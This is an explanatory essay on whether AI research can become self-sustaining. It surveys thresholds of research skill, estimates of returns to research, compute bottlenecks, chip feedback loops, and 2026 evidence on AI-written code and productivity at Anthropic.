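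Comparisons between AI and humans work best when they are narrow. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* describes an attempt to place AI models and human experts on one scale of difficulty. The researchers dropped 8 of their 38 benchmarks from the main analysis because difficulty for people did not match difficulty for AI. Most of the rest were technical and scientific, like the work a seed AI has to do. In such fields a laboratory can give a model and an experienced researcher the same problem, chips and deadline, and see which gets further.

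## How good at AI research a system must be

A model that beats an experienced researcher on a given problem may still be unable to keep AI research going without people. Estimates of the minimum skill a system would need to do that, called the software threshold, range from below general human ability to beyond that of any human.

### Who could keep the research going

Good's argument starts from a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. That level of ability would be enough for recursive self-improvement, but Good did not look for the minimum.

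Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel say the machine must match the experts who could design it and understand its own design well enough to think of improvements. They reason that by the time anyone builds a machine with the full range of human abilities, some people will understand how it works, so a machine that competes with "the best that the human intellect can achieve" can understand it too. But engineers have improved language models without knowing what most of the parameters do, so the requirement is better read as an ability to do those engineers' jobs than as understanding.

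Hall wants a community of machine scientists, because a single scientist can spend a lifetime stuck on a mistaken theory. Thousands of copies of one model would not supply the variety he wants. He guesses that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and he suspects that the average human mind falls just short of what unlimited improvement takes. A sped-up machine with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. These numbers deserve little weight because, as Hall notes, IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

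Yudkowsky sets the lowest bar. He points out that optimizing compilers already improve on human work without being intelligent. A person can beat a compiler on a short stretch of code, but the compiler is fast and never gets bored, so programmers leave nearly all optimization to it. He thinks an AI with a native feel for code could do the same for larger questions of program design, well before it had human-level general intelligence.

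But he warns that the weaker an AI is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand, so at first it would have to work on small parts with simple measures of success that its programmers supply. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description rather well, since it never changed its language model and relied on tests that people had written.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky describes a code specialist that would work alongside programmers, while Hall and Loosemore describe a system that could replace them. A system might therefore speed up AI research for years before it could do the research alone.

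### The next step of the ladder

Yudkowsky also sorted self-improving systems by how well they can keep finding improvements. The simplest has a fixed set of routines and stops once it has applied them everywhere. A better one can search for improvements, but each takes several times as much computing as the last, and it finds only certain kinds. A still better one can always find many small improvements, but its programmers must make it intelligent enough to find new kinds. In the most advanced stage he describes, the system's own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to do this.

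Yudkowsky also imagined a more advanced system that no longer needs programmers. Once it has made all the improvements it can find, it is intelligent enough to find the next set. He calls this climbing the next step of the "intelligence ladder".

No level of skill at AI research is enough by itself to keep a system improving, because the skill it needs depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. A mediocre AI researcher might go a long way if each improvement is only slightly harder than the last, but even an expert system could run out of improvements it can find if the difficulty rises quickly. AIDE² found most of its gains in the first half of its run, as one would expect of a system that is using up the improvements within its reach.

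### A condition for growth

The ladder question is easier to answer with a measure of progress. Economists who study AI mostly use software efficiency, the useful work a system does with a given amount of computation. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If doubling the total research effort makes software four times as efficient, r is 2.

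Suppose that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that research speed is proportional to software efficiency. The last assumption is natural if AI does the research, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Efficiency grows as total research raised to the power r, so doubling efficiency means multiplying total research by 2^(1/r).
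2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
3. The research also goes twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 0.5, for example, total research has to quadruple each time efficiency doubles. The first doubling takes 3 new units of research (from 1 to 4), and the second takes 12 (from 4 to 16). The second is four times the work done at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long.

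| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

If r is above 1, each step improves AI research enough that the next step comes sooner, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. This is the simplest model of a software intelligence explosion, and it deals with skill only by assuming that AI can do all the research.

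Progress could still be fast at first if r were below 1. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers could make the first doubling of software efficiency very quick. If that doubling took one month and r were 0.5, the next three would take two, four and eight months, and software would become 16 times as efficient in 15 months before progress became slow.

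### Ideas get harder to find

The main reason to expect a low r is that researchers can make each discovery only once, and later gains take more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that language model developers have already made: removing duplicated text from their training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

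The usual way to write this down comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general:

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is the research effort at a given time and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so r falls if researchers duplicate more work or if ideas become harder to find at a faster rate.

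Diminishing returns are central to the philosopher David Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If every field behaves like this, each improvement a machine makes to itself should be harder than the one before.

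That is a strong reply to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a much weaker argument that no explosion can happen, because r can be above 1 while ideas get harder to find. Over the roughly four decades that Bloom and his colleagues studied, chip density doubled about 20 times while yearly research effort doubled a little over four times, which puts r for chip density near 5. Chips are a poor guide to software, and progress in chips also required ever more expensive factories. But the example shows that the argument depends on how steeply returns diminish, since both sides agree that they do.

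### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as the measure of research effort and compared it with the growth of software efficiency. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields.

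Tadepalli compares a new estimate with theirs and three others. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided the pace of software progress in several areas by the growth of research effort. Davidson and Tom Houlden based their estimate on computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues based theirs on computer chess. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each central estimate.

| Estimate | Central r | Range | Data | Second doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
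|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess | 13.8 months |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly the cost of running language models | 11.5 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision | 10.7 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision | 10.4 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models | 8.7 months |
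| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | Several areas of software | – |

Most of the central figures are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, so the data are consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down. Several estimates also share authors and methods, so the table has fewer independent estimates than rows.

The new estimate in the table shows how few measurements go into such a figure. Tadepalli starts with the rate of decline in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Pooling this with three estimates based on training gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, r, is 1.07. If efficiency had grown 2.2-fold a year, r would have been below 1.

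Ho and Whitfill acknowledge several weaknesses in their numbers. Papers on language models leave out research that began elsewhere, such as the work in computer vision that contributed a lot to "residual connections", a feature of network design that language models commonly use. Counting academic research as well would probably raise r, because academic research effort has likely grown more slowly than that of the companies. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

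They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. If computing counts for two-thirds of the research input and staff for the rest, their figures give an r of about 0.96. They calculate that if the supply of chips for experiments stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew, the effective value of every estimate would fall to a third, putting them all below 1.

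A deeper problem is that Jones designed the formula for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The formula has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress immediately, when in reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill prefer running experiments to refining the statistics further. One proposal is to randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and measure how much each group discovers.

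### The tasks left to people

All of this assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Suppose instead that a project takes people 100 hours and AI can do 90 of those hours' work instantly. People still need ten hours for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast, and a faster AI would not speed it up further. If AI could do 99 hours' work, the project would go a hundred times as fast, so the last few tasks matter far more than their share of the original work suggests.

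The limit loosens if researchers can make up for less of one kind of work with more of another, such as running many cheap experiments when nobody has time to choose the best one. Tadepalli's model has a formula for this. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how well one task substitutes for another. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is tenfold if tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is about 370-fold. This is an enormous difference, and economists who model AI-driven growth have mostly taken their values from studies of how capital replaces labour in the wider economy. Nobody knows whether those values suit an AI laboratory.

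Tadepalli built the model because the standard one treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and separates AI's efficiency on tasks it can already do from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

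An explosion then requires each doubling of total research to more than double both efficiency and the limit imposed by the remaining human tasks. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the AI researchers end up waiting for people. If efficiency is what lags, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks with no increase in AI labour. Full automation isn't necessary, provided the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

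In the table, the returns to efficiency are 1.07, just above the required 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates, from the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting returns to capability are 3.45, well above that threshold.

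Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of simulations in which an explosion occurred, not the probability of one. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

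The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more useful than the 49%, but it depends on a doubtful measure of capability. The model measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A researcher may take only an hour to decide which project to abandon, yet that decision may be harder for an AI than a week of programming. If some tasks resist automation for reasons other than length, a longer time horizon won't solve the problem, and capability could be the obstacle after all. The model also covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not any shortage of chips for training or experiments.

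### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

A different approach drops the idea that the threshold is a level of skill. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) ÷ increase in difficulty

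Suppose a slightly better model could raise its developers' productivity by 3%, but a third of that gain never reaches the next model because some ideas fail testing or go unused, leaving 2%. If the advance also makes further progress 1.6% harder, the reproduction number is 2 divided by 1.6, or 1.25. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if this number is above 1, and its effects fade if the number is below 1. Turing raised the same question by analogy with an atomic pile.

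In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is poor evidence that AI research has become self-sustaining. Research could also pass the threshold unnoticed, because progress with a reproduction number just above 1 looks much like ordinary progress. A mediocre AI researcher whose results feed readily into the next model might cross the threshold even if a brilliant one whose results rarely get used does not.

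The time needed to develop a successor limits how fast the gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a six-month development cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most about 56% a year, however many researchers work on it. The reproduction number can also fall back below 1 as a line of research runs out of easy discoveries, until somebody finds a new approach.

Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.8 by itself, and each learns enough from the other to add 0.3. Together they reach 1.1, so improvements grow across the pair even though neither could sustain them alone. A company that measured only its own loop would find 0.8 and miss this growth.

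Burtsev presents the paper's numerical scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. Applying the formula to a real laboratory would require knowing how much a better model raises productivity in developing the next one. Existing tests of AI research skill do not measure this.

### How far the growth could go

When r is 2, the doubling times in the earlier table shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop applying at some point. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines what might cause this first.

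The equations behind such results treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain began to help immediately. In practice, an improved system can't help with the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the length of one such round of improvement the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, even one second, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so growth can't reach infinity by any date, however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential. The standard equations leave out this possibility because in them anything faster than exponential reaches infinity.

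Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations can approach zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so if nothing else changed, they would probably run out of improvements.

Ord finds it plausible that growth will begin exponentially, at the pace of human researchers. It would then accelerate as automation shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. It might level off well before any ultimate limit on intelligence, for instance because the AI runs short of training data.

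Models based on efficiency may also understate what could happen. Ord points out that they describe a growing supply of AI labour of fixed quality. Developers can also use that labour to make AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that gave better results. This objection points in the opposite direction from the others, and nobody has a good way to model gains in intelligence because intelligence has no agreed unit.

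Ord doubts that measurement can settle the question. Returns above 1 over some period are only weak evidence for an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later. A process close to the borderline is especially hard to predict, because small differences there completely change the long-run outcome and the available measurements are rough. The estimate of 1.07 for r is close to the borderline, and it comes from a few years in which people did most of the research.

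For some time, a society trying to keep up with AI might not notice the difference between an intelligence explosion and a constant speed-up. Ord gives the example of progress becoming ten times faster and then staying at that rate. This would not meet any definition of an explosion, but each year would still bring ten years' worth of progress.

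## Whether better software is enough without more hardware

The simplest models of an intelligence explosion hold the stock of chips fixed and let only the software improve. How far AI could advance this way depends on whether its progress is limited mainly by ideas or by computing power. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, addressed this question by examining a popular argument for human-level AI before 2060. According to that argument, computers as powerful as the brain would be cheap within a few decades, and the software would probably follow within another two decades.

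Critics replied that having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, partly agreed. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without comparable growth in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare ideas that have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

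### Which piece comes last

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will need about the largest machine its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left to run more copies of it, so an intelligence explosion can at first go only as fast as the supply of chips grows.

If software is the last requirement to be met, chips will have kept improving while researchers looked for the right ideas. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and the software arrives 20 years after a project could first have afforded to run it. The same budget would then pay for about 1,000 copies (2^10) from the first day, or fewer copies at higher speed. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, could make the intelligence explosion very abrupt. Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and suddenly,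 and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

Loosemore makes a similar contrast. An AI that needs a rare supercomputer might take five years to double its intelligence, while one that runs on ordinary hardware might take two months.

Sandberg's account leaves out training. A company that spends all it can on training a language model can still run a great many copies of it afterwards, so hardware can limit AI progress and still leave an overhang. This overhang is less surprising than the one Sandberg feared, because developers release a series of weaker models first and already run many copies of those.

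Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run:

1. OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day.
2. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day.
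3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers.

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that an AI with expert research skill would cost about as much to run as current models do. If it cost 100 times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ.

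### Experiments need chips too

Twenty million AI researchers could produce many ideas, but they would still have to test them, and testing an idea takes just as many chips whether a person or a machine thought of it. Chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time. As the easy discoveries run out, each new one is likely to take more experiments.

AI companies already spend heavily on trials. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Most of the rest went on experiments, broadly defined to include generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors, but Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself.

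Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern in the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI. Final runs took 22.6% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of computing operations may differ, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

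A company that spends heavily on experiments might still manage with fewer. It may have bought more chips simply because that was a cheaper way to make progress than hiring more researchers. The argument depends on how well research labour can replace computing power when labour becomes very cheap.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can take the place of another. In a common model with equal weights on the two inputs,

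research output = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/e

and e is the elasticity. Output here means the pace of research. With one unit of compute and one of labour, output is 1 whatever the elasticity.

If e is 0.5, then p is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/labour). With compute fixed at 1, output approaches 2 as labour grows without limit, because 1/labour approaches zero, so an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would only double the pace.

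If e is 2, then p is ½ and the formula becomes (½√compute + ½√labour)². Multiplying labour by 10,000 gives (½ + 50)², or about 2,550. The table shows how the pace changes at these and two other elasticities, with compute fixed at one unit.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
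| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

Twenty million copies would be 10,000 times a research staff of 2,000, so the differences in that column matter a great deal. The elasticity matters much less with ten times the labour.

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps the pace of research, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. If it is above 1, there is no cap, and the usual condition that r must exceed 1 applies. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work feeds back, so r would have to exceed 2 if labour and compute had equal weights.

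Sceptics have borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from one study of American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times the current pace. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, gives a range of economists' estimates from about 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the current pace.

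### Estimates from AI laboratories

A factory is a poor model of an AI laboratory, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company for one year. The data include staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and the computing used for training.

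The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 uses four times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much, because extra compute is of little use without people to direct it.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model. The first counts research compute in raw operations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could replace compute very well. The second counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models and gives −0.10. Elasticity can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

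The versions give different results because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on operations as the price fell, as they would if compute were replacing labour. Experiments at a fixed fraction of the largest models' size became more expensive because those models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments too, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

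Neither version is clearly right. The first uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. The first estimate also fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way.

The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. Epoch AI's figures suggest that experiments cost OpenAI several times as much as its final runs in 2024.

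Both versions also treat every researcher as equally able. They therefore say little about researchers who think faster or have better ideas.

### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought argues that compute will constrain AI research less than capital constrains factories. Most studies of factories observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by many thousands. Estimates of how easily labour can replace capital also tend to be higher over longer periods, probably because businesses find new ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. People take years to reorganise in this way, but fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in weeks.

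Developers can save compute by running smaller experiments. They already predict how large models will perform from tests on much smaller ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-sized test. Forethought adds that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-full-sized experiments the world could run. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't strictly necessary. However, a method can look promising in a small model and fail in a large one, and small tests may become less informative as the largest models grow.

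Researchers can also choose experiments better. They can drop weak ideas before testing them, design tests that settle more than one question, and stop a run as soon as it is clearly failing. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. This is a guess from a small group, but it suggests that better judgment can get much more out of the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

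A third reply is that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can repeat last year's experiments on half the chips, or run twice as many on the same number. The fixed input in the economists' model then isn't really fixed. But if the company uses the gain to make its largest model more capable, and useful tests have to be a tenth of that model's size, each test still takes a tenth as many chips as the full run, so the company can run no more tests than before. Chan and colleagues also argue that the efficiency gains cancel out if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models.

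Some improvements, such as better software around a model, need little training. Forethought argues that limited compute can stop an intelligence explosion only if it blocks every route to better AI. That seems too strong, because the routes that need little training may run out of improvements first.

Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds the lower ceilings implausible. It thinks compute would then matter little early in an explosion. But the results of the formula differ noticeably across that range fairly early. With a thousand times the labour, the pace rises about 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

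In the same essay, Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training grows 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. That is about five years of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured for recent years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The forecasts are consistent, but they come from the same organisation and share many assumptions.

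Compute could also limit progress through training, even if experiments cost nothing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only about 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the best algorithms, in other words, pay off only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

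capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to a million changes nothing until T grows as well.

This may not be a permanent feature of algorithms, since developers who expected ever larger training runs had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that suit a fixed supply, but nobody knows how many they would find.

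### Designing and making more chips

Self-improvement need not rely on software alone, because AI can also help to improve and produce chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two loops that are slower than the software loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Better chips then support better AI, which designs still better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories, and eventually mine the materials.

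They expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have records of how their own staff do it. Improving chip technology is harder to automate, because experienced engineers pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, outside AI companies, and tests have to take place in the physical world. They expect production to be automated last because it needs advanced robots.

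| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone could keep progress accelerating | Chance together with the faster loops | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | – | 10^13 |
| Chip technology | Perhaps a year to make as many chips as already exist | 65% | 75% | a further 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | a further 10^5, or 10^14 using all the Sun's energy |

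The percentages are Davidson and colleagues' own judgments and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. For chip technology, they rely on historical data in which each doubling of research inputs brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. For production, they argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that if the robots also improve the design, output more than doubles. Scarce materials could work against this, although better methods have usually made up for shortages.

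The slower loops therefore look more likely to keep accelerating but less likely to surprise anyone. If software progress stalls for lack of chips, these loops could restart it, but only at the pace of factories. Loosemore wonders whether intelligence could shorten even physical delays. For example, an AI might seem to have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow before testing a new way of making chips, but find a tiny experiment that gives the answer sooner. Nobody can know in advance how often such shortcuts exist.

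The supply of chips isn't fixed either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues treat this kind of spending as a feedback loop too, in which more capable models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. This loop is already operating without any AI designing a chip. It also faces obstacles that better software can't remove. For example, local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

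### Two assessments from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI's feedback loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though the loops appear to be getting stronger. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to this score. They estimate the returns to research at about 1, so for progress to keep accelerating, those 6.5 points must also multiply research productivity by about 2.7, which they calculate as about 15% per point.

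The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. However, they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the latest points could have raised productivity by much more than the average. They call the evidence on replacing compute with labour inconclusive.

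Chan and colleagues are more inclined to expect an explosion. They calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if the returns to research stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else slowed it. The calculation leaves out compute. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing estimates of r may be too high, because they come from years when compute grew rapidly, and some of the gains attributed to software may have needed more chips.

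Chan and colleagues find the evidence on compute itself mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established that experiments must grow that way. They want governments to require AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

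A more direct test would be a randomised experiment like those Ho and Whitfill favour, but varying labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would have to be implausibly precise, because in the equal-weights model doubling labour alone raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. Only a much larger change in labour would clearly separate the two cases, and AI companies can now try one.

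## How much of AI research AI did in 2026

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what AI companies and outside evaluators recorded in 2026 about the research that the companies' staff and models did together.

### Anthropic's code and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The true share may be a little higher, because the method misses some of Claude's code and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

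Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over 80% of that writing. They save 24% of their time, so they can do about 1.3 times as much research, not five times as much. The gain is smaller if they have to check what the AI wrote.

Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work if it would never have assigned anyone to do it.

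Still, an eightfold increase in code is hard to explain without a substantial gain in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. In one simple model, coding and everything else matter equally and researchers divide their time as before, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa assumes that the code is as good as before and no more verbose. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

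Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of giving well-calibrated answers to such questions.

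Two of Anthropic's experiments measure research more directly. In one, the company gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The experiment is a little like the compounding test because every model starts from the same program, and it shows that successive models have become much better at one part of improving AI. But the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold speedup here does not mean that real training runs will become 52 times as fast.

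In the other experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

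### How much faster the models improved

How quickly a company's models improve is a more useful measure than code. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, estimating this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free for the work.

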